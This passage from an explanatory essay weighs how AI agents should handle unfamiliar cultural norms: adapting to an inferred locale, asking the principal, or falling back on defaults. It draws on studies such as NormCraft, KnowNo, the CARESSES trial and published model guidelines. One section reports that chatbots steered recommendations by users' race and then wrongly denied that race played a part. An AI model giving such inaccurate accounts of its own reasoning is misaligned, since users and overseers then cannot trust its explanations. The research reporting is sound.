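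The result depends on the accuracy of both estimates. Language models seem to be fairly good at the first. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a comparison in which they inferred nationality from names much better than earlier neural networks did. But a person's nationality doesn't establish which customs they follow, and Miao and colleagues found that models often identify a user's background correctly and then fail to use it in their answers.

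### Getting a model to use local norms

The simplest method is to name the country in the prompt. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* recommends this as easy and flexible. Naming the country brought the GPT models' answers closer to local values in most of the countries and territories studied, but in 19–29% of them it failed to reduce the bias or made it worse. The tests used survey questions about values, so the results may not predict how a model handles everyday situations such as a dinner invitation.

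Later results are mixed. Borah and colleagues told six models to answer as someone of a participant's country, age and gender, and compared how often the models and the participants let personal preference override the norm. The average error fell for OLMo (from 0.278 to 0.217) and Qwen (from 0.188 to 0.146), rose for DeepSeek (from 0.092 to 0.128), and changed little for the others. The two models that improved had started with large errors, so the demographic details may mainly help models that do poorly without them.

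*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which five models turned 14 cultural cases into structured descriptions for a reasoning program. Naming the country barely changed how closely the descriptions matched the reference in meaning, and for four of the five models it made them match less closely in structure. Each model tried each case only once per prompt, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit either. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) also cites earlier work that found only limited gains on value surveys.

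A developer can give the model the norms themselves instead of just the name of the place. Zhang and colleagues built NormCraft to do this with two language models. A norm generator reads the situation and writes down the norms that apply, then a responder reads both and answers. Only the generator receives special training, so developers can attach it to different responders without retraining them.

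To train the generator, the researchers took 610 norm statements from 124 countries and regions. For many of these, another model wrote three scenes: one where a person has not yet acted, one where the person follows the norm, and one where the person breaks it. The generator had to recover the same norm from all three, which teaches it to separate what people do from what others expect of them.

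The main test was SafeWorld, a set of 483 questions with reference norms. "Coverage" is the share of answers that contain at least one claim matching the reference. "Faithfulness" is the average share of an answer's claims about norms that match the reference. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, wrote all the answers, and a language model scored them.

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Responder answers directly | 52.4% | 31.7% |
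| Responder receives retrieved norms | 49.1% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuned responder | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| Untrained norm generator | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| NormCraft's trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Having a model write down the norms as a separate step produced most of the gain in coverage, even without training. The generator in the table is larger than the responder, but size doesn't seem to explain the gain, because an untrained generator of the same size as the responder reached 75.4%. Two human annotators checked 50 of the questions and found a similar pattern. For coverage, they gave the trained generator 73%, the untrained one with three examples 75%, and direct answers 51%. The difference between the two generators is well within chance. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by asking a model to list the relevant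 norms first.

The benefit also depends on the test. On CultureBank, a second set of questions, NormCraft raised coverage only from 81.3% to 81.6%, and the fine-tuned responder scored higher on faithfulness. Across 14 responders, NormCraft helped the smallest models most.

Retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, did worse than no help on SafeWorld. The archive contained only the norms from NormCraft's training set, so many questions may have had no good match, and a larger archive might do better. But a model would still have to judge whether a retrieved norm applies. For example, an assistant that retrieved the Chinese taboo on giving clocks might apply it to a clock that isn't a gift.

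Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it on further examples. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture and had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese rate several models' answers. The researchers asked international students to write questions about social norms, partly inspired by online posts about culture shock. Training on the ratings raised the social-norm scores of Google's Gemma2-9B from 7.55 to 7.90 out of 10 for Chinese, from 6.33 to 6.93 for Arabic and from 5.67 to 5.80 for Japanese. Each score is based on only 30 questions. The weaker Mistral-7B also improved in Chinese and Arabic, but hardly at all in Japanese (from 2.40 to 2.43).

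Fine-tuning can also damage other abilities. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their responder to write culturally appropriate answers, its accuracy on a multiple-choice social studies test fell from 94.0% to 83.5%. The separate generator raised accuracy to 97.7%.

None of these methods applies the formula's weighting. NormCraft, for example, generates norms without confidence estimates and has no way to resolve conflicts between them. If the assistant has the wrong locale, a better norm generator will only describe the wrong customs in more detail.

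### A care robot that knew its users' culture

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested adaptation on care home residents in their own rooms. It recruited from eight homes in England and one in Japan. Thirty-three people, with an average age of 82, completed the trial. Fifteen identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese.

The researchers randomly assigned residents to one of three groups. Twelve used a culturally competent version of Pepper, a talking humanoid robot about four feet tall. Eleven used a more limited version, and ten received their usual care with no robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, in which they could talk to it, play games, watch videos or call their families.

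The culturally competent robot knew which culture the resident identified with, so it might greet an English resident with a wave and bring up football or the Second World War. The limited robot had to guess, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots adjusted to what the resident had said, but only the culturally competent one extended what it learned to related subjects.

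On a scale from 0 to 100, emotional wellbeing rose from 83.0 to 89.3 among residents with the culturally competent robot, barely changed among those with the limited one (74.2 to 74.9), and fell from 82.8 to 67.6 among those with no robot. The difference between the residents with the culturally competent robot and those with no robot was statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect on loneliness or physical health.

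This result is stronger evidence about having a robot than about cultural adaptation. Much of the difference came from the decline among the ten residents without one, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed to miss out. The researchers report no significant advantage for the culturally competent robot over the limited one. Residents with the culturally competent robot had better overall mental health, and emotional problems restricted their daily activities less, but both differences narrowly missed significance (p-values between 0.05 and 0.07, against a threshold of 0.05).

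Residents also rated their robot's cultural competence on a scale from 0 to 28. After one week, the culturally competent robot scored 20.8 and the limited one 19.5. By the end, the scores were 22.4 and 21.3, so the limited robot had gained slightly more. Learning about the individual may have been as useful as starting with the right culture, although both groups were also getting used to the machine.

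The trial also didn't compare adaptation with asking or with a cautious default. The limited robot guessed, and its guesses could be odd, as with the sumo. *The CARESSES study protocol* describes this robot as having the same functions but a less valid and reliable form of cultural competence. For safety, the robots stayed in one spot during each session, so the trial gives no evidence on how a robot should move around someone's home.

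### Stereotypes, mixed backgrounds and mimicry

The most common objection is that an agent which infers culture from cues will stereotype people. Kantharuban and colleagues sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned an organisation or activity associated with a racial group, and some used dialect. The chatbots changed their recommendations most when the user stated a race, but they also changed them consistently when the user only mentioned an associated organisation or activity. Dialect had little effect on the recommendations but did affect how the chatbots described them. They told Black users about buses and subways, and Hispanic users about bike lanes, although all the users had given the same transport needs.

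The researchers then asked the chatbots whether race had influenced the recommendations, and the answers were unreliable. Even when Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer was no, the neighbourhoods it had suggested to Black users were 17.8% Black on average, compared with 11.3% when the request contained no information about identity. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

*Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) reports that replacing nationalities with names typical of them in a bias test reduced stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them.

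Weighting answers part of this objection, because a surname is weak evidence and should have a small effect. What the agent does with the inference also matters. A family that follows British customs loses almost nothing if the Manchester assistant drops the clock from its list, but ordering red paper and a pair of everything makes a visible assumption about who the colleague is. Cues can therefore justify avoiding an offence more easily than displaying cultural knowledge.

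The formula assumes that each person has one background, so it doesn't fit people with two cultures. A 70% chance of British customs doesn't describe a household that follows British customs at work and Chinese ones when a grandmother visits. A developer can add "both" as another possible background, but then has to work out what is appropriate for it. Miao and colleagues cite bicultural people as one reason to be careful about personalising answers. They tested their models on units of measurement because countries standardise these but not norms.

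An agent that adapts to migrants' country of origin would hold them to customs they may have left behind. The study by Borah and colleagues suggests this is a real risk. Across the models tested, the norm was more likely to override personal preference in Asian and Middle Eastern settings than in Western ones. It was also more likely to do so when the person acting came from the same country as the host. A colleague who left Shanghai twenty years ago could therefore face stricter expectations from the assistant than from her relatives. The model Mistral usually favored the norm even when both people in the scene preferred to ignore it. Human participants, by contrast, agreed with each other least when they judged scenes set in their own country.

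Even accurate adaptation can seem false. West and colleagues asked 97 Canadians, all White and of Western heritage, to read about a man with two cultures. Those who read that he changed his behaviour to suit each culture rated him less authentic and therefore less likeable, trustworthy and warm, though not less competent. In a separate study, 127 people with two cultures remembered feeling less authentic when they had changed their behaviour in this way. If people react this way to a person adapting to his own cultures, they may be harsher on software that imitates a culture it has no part in, especially if it does so to sell them something.

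The objection is partly cultural. West and colleagues cite research in which Japanese participants, unlike those in the United Kingdom, Australia and Germany, saw a self that changes with context as more of a true self. The Canadians also knew the man was switching, but someone who receives a single well-chosen present doesn't see a switch. The danger is greater when an assistant writes to many people for one principal, because two friends might compare messages and find that the principal seems to have two personalities.

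### Starting local and accepting correction

Supporters reply to all these objections that the local norm should be a starting point that people can change. The CARESSES robot worked this way, starting with a person's culture and then adapting to the individual. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users clarify their circumstances, contest a norm the system has generated, and decline advice based on it. Kantharuban and colleagues want users to know when a system has inferred their identity, and to control how and when it uses that information.

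For this to work, the agent has to state its assumption before it acts. Asking a chatbot afterwards is unreliable, because the chatbots in that study often wrongly denied that race had played a part. The Manchester assistant could record the locales it considered and tell the principal, "I've left out clocks in case the family follows Chinese gift customs." The principal could then correct it or tell it to stop making such guesses.

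Correction works best when the person whose culture is at issue uses the system, as the care home residents do. The colleague can't change the assistant's settings, and she can object only after opening the present. Only the principal can correct the assistant in time, and he may not know what his colleague's family observes. If the assistant has to show him its assumption and wait for a reply, it is close to asking him a question.

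## The case for asking

The Manchester assistant estimated a 30% chance that the colleague's household follows Chinese gift customs, but the principal may have known whether it does. Supporters of asking argue that an agent should draw on what people already know before it relies on an estimate, and that the answer is usually worth sending a short message.

### What one answer can settle

People usually know which norms apply in their own homes, and often in their friends' homes too. The principal may have eaten at the colleague's home, or may remember what the office sent when the colleague's first child was born. If the principal replies, "Her family keeps Chinese customs, but she collects clocks", the agent learns both which customs the family follows and that the colleague is an exception to the one against giving clocks. It could not have learned about the exception from a survey or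 etiquette guide.

The earlier figures show what a question is worth. Without asking, the assistant's best choice was the blanket, with a 56.5% chance of being the better present. If it learned for certain which customs the household follows, it would buy the clock under British customs and the blanket under Chinese ones:

0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.705

Asking therefore raises the chance of choosing the better present from about 57% to about 71%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the colleague's own taste, and a fuller answer could reduce that too.

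Some researchers who work on cultural adaptation are wary of guessing who someone is. Miao and colleagues warn that personalising answers by culture can "overcorrect" what the user wanted. One of Zhang and colleagues' prompts for their norm generator includes the instruction "Do not infer cultural identities from names or language." If the generator follows this instruction, the request or a person must establish whose norms are relevant.

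The language someone writes in is often a misleading guide to where they live, because people write in whichever language they find comfortable. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts on matters such as unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin, without naming a country. With no further instructions, models developed in the United States assumed China in 43% of their answers to the Mandarin prompts and 0.4% to the English ones. For models developed in China, the figures were 62% and 8%. A Mandarin speaker living in Manchester could easily receive the wrong country's rules. Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location or state at the start which place its answer assumes. They studied law and administration rather than manners, but when someone asks in Mandarin for help with a present, the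 language is no better evidence of where the recipient lives.

### The steps of a clarifying question

An agent first has to check whether the right action depends on the locale. It can do this by comparing what it would do in each plausible locale. For the nursery present, the assistant would choose the clock under British customs and the blanket under Chinese customs, so the locale matters. If the blanket were the right choice under both, the assistant could order it without finding out which customs the family follows.

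The agent then has to decide whether to ask about the difference. The choice between yellow and green wrapping paper may depend on the locale but matter very little. Asking is more worthwhile before an act that is hard to undo, such as sending a present, though exactly when to ask depends on how much harm breaking the norm would do and how disruptive the question would be.

The agent also has to choose whom to ask. For a present, the principal is the obvious choice, because he is entitled to decide what goes out in his name and asking him doesn't spoil the surprise. The colleague knows her own customs better, but a question from her co-worker's software may put her in an awkward position. A mutual friend is sometimes the best person to ask, but the assistant should get the principal's permission before telling anyone else about the present. In a home, the affected person is often the better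 choice. The teenage son knows whether the robot may open his drawers, even if his mother told it to tidy up.

The question must then separate the options that are still open. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) define a clarification as a rewording of an unclear question that settles its meaning. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A valid clarification must lead to exactly one answer, which must also be a correct answer to the original question. Two clarifications that lead to the same answer count as the same.

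These requirements also work well for questions about manners. "What are your colleague's cultural preferences?" fails because almost any reply would still leave several presents to choose from. Asking whether her family comes from Shanghai or Beijing is pointless if the assistant would avoid clocks in either case. A better message is: "I'm choosing between a nursery clock and a blanket. Some Chinese families consider a clock an unlucky present. Would hers mind?" This gives the options and the reason for asking, so the principal can reply in one word. When people can't state the norm, such as how warm a card should sound, the assistant can show the principal two drafts and let him pick.

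Finally, the agent should remember the answer, whom it concerns, and who gave it. A note such as "Her mother dislikes clocks as presents" is more useful than "No clocks," which is too broad.

### KnowNo's rule for when to ask

An agent needs some way to decide how much doubt justifies a question. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a formal rule for robots that take spoken or written instructions. They called their system KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a shortlist with a known chance of containing the right option. The language models they used are long out of date, but the rule works with any model that gives confidence scores. In its basic form, it has five steps:

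1. The developers collect example situations, such as 400 of them, and label the right action in each. For every example, they record 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action. A high score means that the model doubted the right action.
2. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and find the score q̂ that roughly a share 1 − ε of the examples do not exceed. With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q̂ is the 341st score counting from the lowest.
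3. In a new situation, the model writes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, as if answering a multiple-choice question.
4. The program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q̂ is 0.80, so the threshold is 0.20, and the assistant gives the clock a probability of 0.50, the blanket 0.30, baby clothes 0.12, money 0.05 and anything else 0.03. The clock and the blanket both pass, so the assistant asks about those two. If the clock had scored 0.85, nothing else could have passed, and the assistant would have bought it without asking. (These numbers are again only illustrative.)

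The method guarantees that the shortlist contains the right action with probability at least 1 − ε if new situations come from the same population as the examples. The right action drops off the list only when its score exceeds q̂, which happened in about 15% of the examples. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a worse model produces longer shortlists and asks for help more often. In a kitchen task with a target of 85%, Google's PaLM-2L planned correctly in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which the researchers tested without the physical robot, also planned correctly in 87% of cases but needed help in 86%. When PaLM-2L never asked for help, it planned correctly in only 62% of trials.

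In another experiment, closer to the problem of household preferences, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person who liked eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets. The instructions revealed only some of these preferences. Asking questions raised the share of correct plans from 41% to 76%, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of trials, which many people would find exhausting.

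The rule has two weaknesses when an assistant is unsure about norms. Like the formula for weighting locales, it ignores how bad a mistake would be, so the assistant could ask whether to buy a grey or a white blanket, yet buy a clock without asking because it is 85% confident. The guarantee is also an average over all situations. If a tenth of an assistant's errands concern households with unfamiliar customs, it could get all of those wrong and still meet an 85% target by doing well enough on the rest. A developer would have to check the error rate separately for different communities, which requires examples from each.

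Later systems still use a threshold. *CoFineLLM* (2025) uses one for robots that plan multi-step missions, and scores each example mission by the planner's worst step. KnowNo assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it settles on. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) covers cases where it can't. The robot acts if one suitable action remains, asks a question if several do, and asks a person to step in and show it what to do if only "none of the above" remains. In ambiguous situations, it did 30% better than earlier methods that did not calibrate the model's confidence.

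That third response is also useful for questions of manners. An assistant that can't think of a suitable present for a bereaved family should tell the principal that it needs help, rather than offer a choice between two bad presents.

### Noticing ambiguity without asking

Chatbots often answer an unclear question even though they would call it unclear if asked whether it was. Su and Cardie measured this in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) with 1,000 factual questions, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. Some were ambiguous because the answer depended on location. For example, the 2018 series of *MasterChef Junior* started on different dates in the United States and the United Kingdom.

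The researchers tested ten GPT, Claude and Qwen models. To measure awareness, they defined ambiguity and told each model to classify the questions. To measure behaviour, they asked the models the same questions in the ordinary way, and another language model checked whether each response asked for clarification. The table gives results for five of the models.

| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked for clarification: ambiguous questions | Asked for clarification: clear questions |
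|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but no model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. The same nine models also called 30–68% of the clear questions ambiguous, so their recognition rates overstate how well they detect ambiguity. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, but it asked slightly more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. If a developer told GPT-4o to ask whenever it judged a request ambiguous, it would query most clear requests too.

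Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages generally made them ask even less. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. An assistant that reads about gift customs before it acts may become less likely to check whether those customs apply to a particular family.

Su and Cardie blame the way developers train these models. Training rewards responses that human raters find helpful, so if raters prefer confident answers over clarifying questions, models learn not to express uncertainty. The remedy would be to reward such questions when a request needs them. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it. Their instructions also told the models to answer directly, which may explain part of the gap, and the models were already old when the study appeared.

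The audit by Wang and Suresh, which included newer models such as GPT-5.4, suggests that instructions strongly affect how models answer. When models developed in the United States received the English prompts without further instructions, about 70% of their answers compared several countries or stayed general. When the researchers demanded a single answer, that share fell to about 8%. An agent on an errand always faces a similar demand, because it has to settle on one option, such as which present to send. Its developer may have to build in the question as a separate step rather than rely on the model to ask.

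### What a question cannot supply

Asking helps only if the agent can use the answer. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) collected 653 questions with photographs from Korean online communities. Many were as vague as "How do I remove this?" GPT-5.1 rewrote each one to spell out what the asker had left unsaid, and human annotators checked the results. The rewritten questions give a rough idea of how well a model could answer if it asked a good question and got a full reply.

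Clarifying the vague questions raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, and more than doubled the score of the much smaller GPT-5 Nano, from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped GPT-5 less, raising its score on the vague questions to 55.6%. With both clear questions and search, it scored 59.7%. This supports asking before searching, since a search is of limited use to an agent that doesn't know what the person means. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of asking, because GPT-5.1 could check names online while rewriting the questions, and a real user might not have known those names.

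Clarifying a question doesn't supply cultural knowledge that a model lacks. Across six models, imperfect answers fell from 3,164 to 2,834 after the questions were rewritten. A language model that sorted these answers by cause attributed 12.7% to missing cultural knowledge before the rewriting and 19.0% afterwards, or roughly 400 and 540 answers. The vague wording had probably hidden some gaps in knowledge, since clearer wording is unlikely to have made the models know less about Korea. In one case, models mistook orange bags beside a rural road for safety markers or wasp traps, when they were sandbags for winter snow. In a small English trial, missing cultural knowledge accounted for only 2.7% of the errors that remained after rewriting.

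The same thing can happen with the gift. The principal confirms that the family follows Chinese customs, but an assistant that has never heard of the clock taboo still buys the clock. It may not even ask which customs the family follows. Tang and colleagues propose that a model should answer if it knows one valid answer, ask if it knows several, and abstain if it knows none. Under that rule, an assistant that knows only British customs would go ahead, because it has no alternative to ask about. They acknowledge that their method leaves out alternatives a model can recognise but not answer. These alternatives matter for manners because an agent can know that gift customs differ in China without knowing how. It should then look them up or ask somebody who knows.

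### Tired principals and polite answers

The most obvious objection to asking is that it wears people out. Wang and Suresh accept that frequent questions add friction and may burden newcomers who don't yet know the right terms, but they didn't measure the effect. A principal who gets a question about every errand may start tapping the first option without reading it. The agent would then be guessing again, but would treat the guess as confirmed.

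Supporters reply that the agent should ask once and store the answer. This works well for lasting facts, such as a friend not drinking, and less well for anything that changes with the occasion. It also means keeping notes on people who never agreed to it. Keeping those notes narrow limits the harm. "No alcohol" is enough for choosing a present, and the agent doesn't need to record the friend's religion or any history of addiction.

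Principals may also not know the recipient's customs, as Martha didn't know Kisho's. The agent can then ask about things the principal has seen. A principal who doesn't know whether clocks are unlucky probably still remembers what his colleague brought when she came to dinner, or whether her mother is staying with her. He may also know whom to ask. The agent should always allow "I don't know" as an answer, because otherwise a guess will look like a confident answer.

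A harder problem arises where politeness calls for refusing an offer before accepting it. If the assistant asks a colleague in Tehran whether she would like a present for the baby, she may well say there is no need, even if she would like one. Ren and colleagues say that KnowNo's guarantee holds only if the person helps faithfully, and they leave human error to future work. Storing answers makes the problem worse, because one polite refusal could stop all presents to that household for years.

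One remedy is to ask about facts instead of wishes. The recipient can answer "Is anyone in the house allergic to wool?" usefully without looking greedy. Another remedy is to offer a choice of two. "Would Thursday or Saturday be better for a delivery?" assumes the present will be sent, so the recipient doesn't have to accept or decline it. A robot serving guests could likewise ask "Tea or coffee?" rather than "Would you like a drink?" But this makes a real refusal harder, and a guest who is fasting needs an easy way to refuse. These remedies are sensible guesses about manners rather than tested methods, and an agent that gets an ambiguous reply may do better to ask a mutual friend.

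Sometimes nobody can answer in time, and the assistant still has to choose something. For example, the principal is on a plane, the friend doesn't know, and the shop's last delivery before the family's party leaves in an hour.

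## The case for defaults

The last delivery leaves in an hour and the assistant has nobody to ask, so it has to use a default. Supporters of defaults think an agent should start with one, rather than use it only as a last resort. They want the agent to follow a fixed way of behaving that its developer has written down, and to depart from it only for a good reason.

### Why start from a fixed rule

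The main advantage of defaults is that they make an assistant predictable. A principal who knows that his assistant always sends new parents something soft, moderately priced and plainly wrapped can decide once whether he is happy with that. If the assistant instead chooses each gift using cues such as a surname or a visiting grandmother, he has to work out each time how it interpreted them. Much of OpenAI's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave, consists of defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a default as the model's "best guess" behaviour when nobody has stated a preference, and says it lets people "anticipate what happens without writing a bespoke instruction set every time".

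A written default is also easier to criticise. If an assistant is meant to follow a published rule and sends a bad present, the principal can see whether the rule was wrong or the assistant ignored it. The principal can't easily tell a poor estimate from bad luck when the assistant estimates probabilities instead.

In OpenAI's view, a more intelligent model would still need defaults. Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. A model also rarely knows the user's full situation, so even a very capable Manchester assistant couldn't deduce whether this particular family minds clocks.

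An assistant that follows a default doesn't have to guess who anyone is. If it never considers the colleague's surname, it can't treat her differently because of it. By contrast, the chatbots that Kantharuban and colleagues tested changed their recommendations depending on the user's race.

A default also lets the agent act without asking the principal a question. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), asking people to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". A tired principal might then approve a clock as a gift for a Chinese recipient, who may associate it with death.

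Defaults are often right, because people in the 90 societies that Eriksson and colleagues surveyed agree about many everyday situations. Housework is an example. In 2016, AI safety researchers described a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and nobody knew how to specify all the common sense this requires. Leibo and colleagues argue that language models already have most of it, so a designer can tell the robot to behave as a human janitor would. That instruction would work for most objects in most countries, but it wouldn't have stopped the robot from throwing away the dried umbilical cord, which looks like rubbish to anyone who doesn't know the family.

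### Four defaults for one present

An assistant that doesn't know the family's customs can fall back on several defaults, and they don't all lead to the same present.

The assistant could follow the principal's own custom. If he usually gives clocks and writes joking cards, it orders the nursery clock and writes a joke. It can learn his habits from past orders, and a colleague who knows him will probably forgive a bad joke because the present is recognisably his. But the assistant can't learn about her habits from his.

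The assistant could follow the majority custom of the most likely country. The delivery address is in Manchester, so it does what most people in Britain would do. On the earlier illustrative figures, that also means buying the clock. This is close to adaptation because it uses the address, but the assistant doesn't try to find out whether the household is typical.

In the formal and deferential option, the assistant treats the colleague as someone of higher standing whom the principal hardly knows. It buys an engraved silver cup, pays for gift-wrapping, and addresses the card to her by title and full name.

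The cautious default, chosen to avoid offence, is the blanket, in yellow paper, with a two-line card and no joke.

The principal's custom and British custom only happen to agree on the clock. If he had grown up in Shanghai, his custom would probably rule out the clock, while British custom would still favour it. Formality and caution can also conflict. Formal presents tend to be expensive, and Park and colleagues found that recipients felt indebted when a gift cost more than they expected. A card that begins "Dear Dr Chen" would also seem cold from someone who has shared her office for ten years.

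Under the cautious default, the assistant finds the locale where each present does worst, then chooses the present whose worst result is best. Under Chinese customs, the clock's chance of being the better present falls to 0.05. The blanket's chance never falls below 0.40, so the assistant buys the blanket. It doesn't use the 70% and 30% estimates, and would still buy the blanket if Chinese customs were only 1% likely.

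That is useful when the assistant can't estimate the probabilities, but it can also make the assistant far too timid. If it counts every custom it has read about, it will eventually find one against blankets and another against whatever it chooses instead, so someone still has to decide which customs are likely enough to count.

### When every option can offend

Sometimes no choice is safe. Suppose the colleague responds to the present by inviting the principal to dinner, and the assistant handles his replies. If her family is Iranian, it's polite to protest before accepting, so an immediate "Yes, please" may look greedy. In other families, the host would take a refusal at face value and feel insulted. Not replying would be rude in either case.

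The same reply can sometimes suit both hosts. "That's so kind, but are you sure it isn't too much trouble with a new baby?" works as a polite protest for an Iranian host and gives a British host an easy chance to repeat the offer. It takes one extra message. If an online invitation has only "accept" and "decline" buttons, the assistant would have to choose which mistake to risk.

### Politeness as a general default

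The best-known argument that one polite manner could work everywhere comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. In *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987), they compared English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They argued that people everywhere care about "face", their public self-image, which has two parts. Positive face is the wish for others' approval, and negative face is the wish to act without others imposing. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other. A criticism threatens positive face, for example, and a request threatens negative face. The seriousness of the threat, W, is a sum:

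W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in that culture. As W rises, people choose more careful ways of speaking. Suppose the assistant needs to know when the colleague will be at home for the delivery:

- With a very small W, it can be blunt: "When are you home?"
- With a larger one, it can be friendly: "We can't wait for you to see this! When are you in?"
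- Beyond that, it can be deferential and offer a way out: "I'm sorry to trouble you. Is there a convenient time, or should the courier leave it with a neighbour?"
- It can also hint: "The courier delivers until six."
- If even a hint would be too much, it can say nothing.

In Brown and Levinson's theory, cultures differ in how they judge social distance (D), relative power (P) and the size of an imposition (R), but they respond to these factors by the same basic logic. This suggests that an agent that doesn't know how large the three are should, by default, assume they are fairly large, apologise for the trouble and make it easy for the other person to refuse. But the theory also implies that someone who receives more deference than a request deserves may conclude that the request is bigger than it looks, or that the relationship is colder than she thought.

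Critics replied that the theory takes a Western idea of politeness, centred on the individual's wish to be left alone, and treats it as universal. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) pointed to the Japanese phrase *dōzo yoroshiku onegaishimasu*, which people say when they are introduced and which literally asks the other person to treat them well. This would count as an imposition under Brown and Levinson's theory, but it is polite because it acknowledges that the speaker depends on the other person. Sachiko Ide (1989) argued that Japanese speakers often use polite forms because the situation requires them, rather than to soften a request. Yueguo Gu (1990) objected that in Chinese, a host who presses an invitation does not normally threaten the guest's negative face.

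These objections weaken the advice to leave people a way out more than the advice to be formal. If Ide is right, formal language is, if anything, more obligatory in Japan than Brown and Levinson supposed. But an invitation that ends "please don't feel you have to come" sounds considerate in Manchester, while a guest who expects the host to insist may think he isn't really welcome. A reply that sounds polite in English can break the rules of taarof. Some languages have no neutral level of formality. An assistant writing ordinary Japanese sentences has to choose between plain and polite verb endings, and either choice implies something about its relationship with the reader.

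### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's published rules combine all three policies. The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority. Defaults at the lowest level, called guidelines, can be overridden by "contextual cues, background knowledge, or user history", even if nobody asks for a change. Only an explicit instruction can override defaults one level higher, such as those on truthfulness and objectivity. OpenAI doesn't let localisation override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Tone and style are mostly guidelines, so a cue about the locale could change how formal a card sounds without anyone requesting it.

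When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating assumptions", and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI wants agents to be more cautious, especially before acts that are hard to reverse. Agents that are still uncertain should make reasonable assumptions "while ensuring acceptability across plausible scenarios", which is close to the cautious default. They should also avoid disrupting "non-users", including the colleague. If a user has trouble with a peer, the model must not message the peer on its own initiative. The same reasoning supports getting the principal's permission before approaching a mutual friend.

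OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the rules for agents to September 2025 and compare an agent to a consultant who works within an agreed scope.

One of the defaults fits everyday norms badly. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have "goals and preferences similar to an average, reasonable human being". That works well when someone pastes in an error message and presumably wants a fix, but there is no average human custom for giving presents. Even an example of careful hedging is specific to certain countries. If a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, the model should preserve the belief in case a child is listening, but a child in Spain would probably expect a mouse to collect the tooth.

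OpenAI has since rewritten the document. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the company's summary of a revision dated 29 October 2026, which reorganised the rules around five values, including human agency and care. The revision also added guidance on context, memory and personalisation, changed some defaults, and removed most of the detailed style guidance. The 2025 wording is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI has reasoned about defaults than of its current rules. Removing the style guidance probably leaves more of a model's manners to its own judgment.

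OpenAI's separate statement on localisation, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), lists "reflecting cultural norms and values" among the things that make AI locally relevant, alongside local languages, accents and laws. But according to the statement, in consumer products such as ChatGPT, "localization may affect language or tone" without changing the substance or balance of facts. That distinction suits a chatbot better than an agent that acts. Choosing a blanket instead of a clock changes neither the tone of an answer nor a fact, so the statement gives little guidance on whether a localised assistant should make that choice.

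Anthropic relies less on specific rules. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it mostly explains its reasons and asks Claude to use judgment. It wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and, where feasible, to act in ways that people with very different values could accept. It also wants Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. Sending every new parent the same blanket would be acceptable to nearly everyone, but it would also make the world slightly more uniform.

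### Whose default it is

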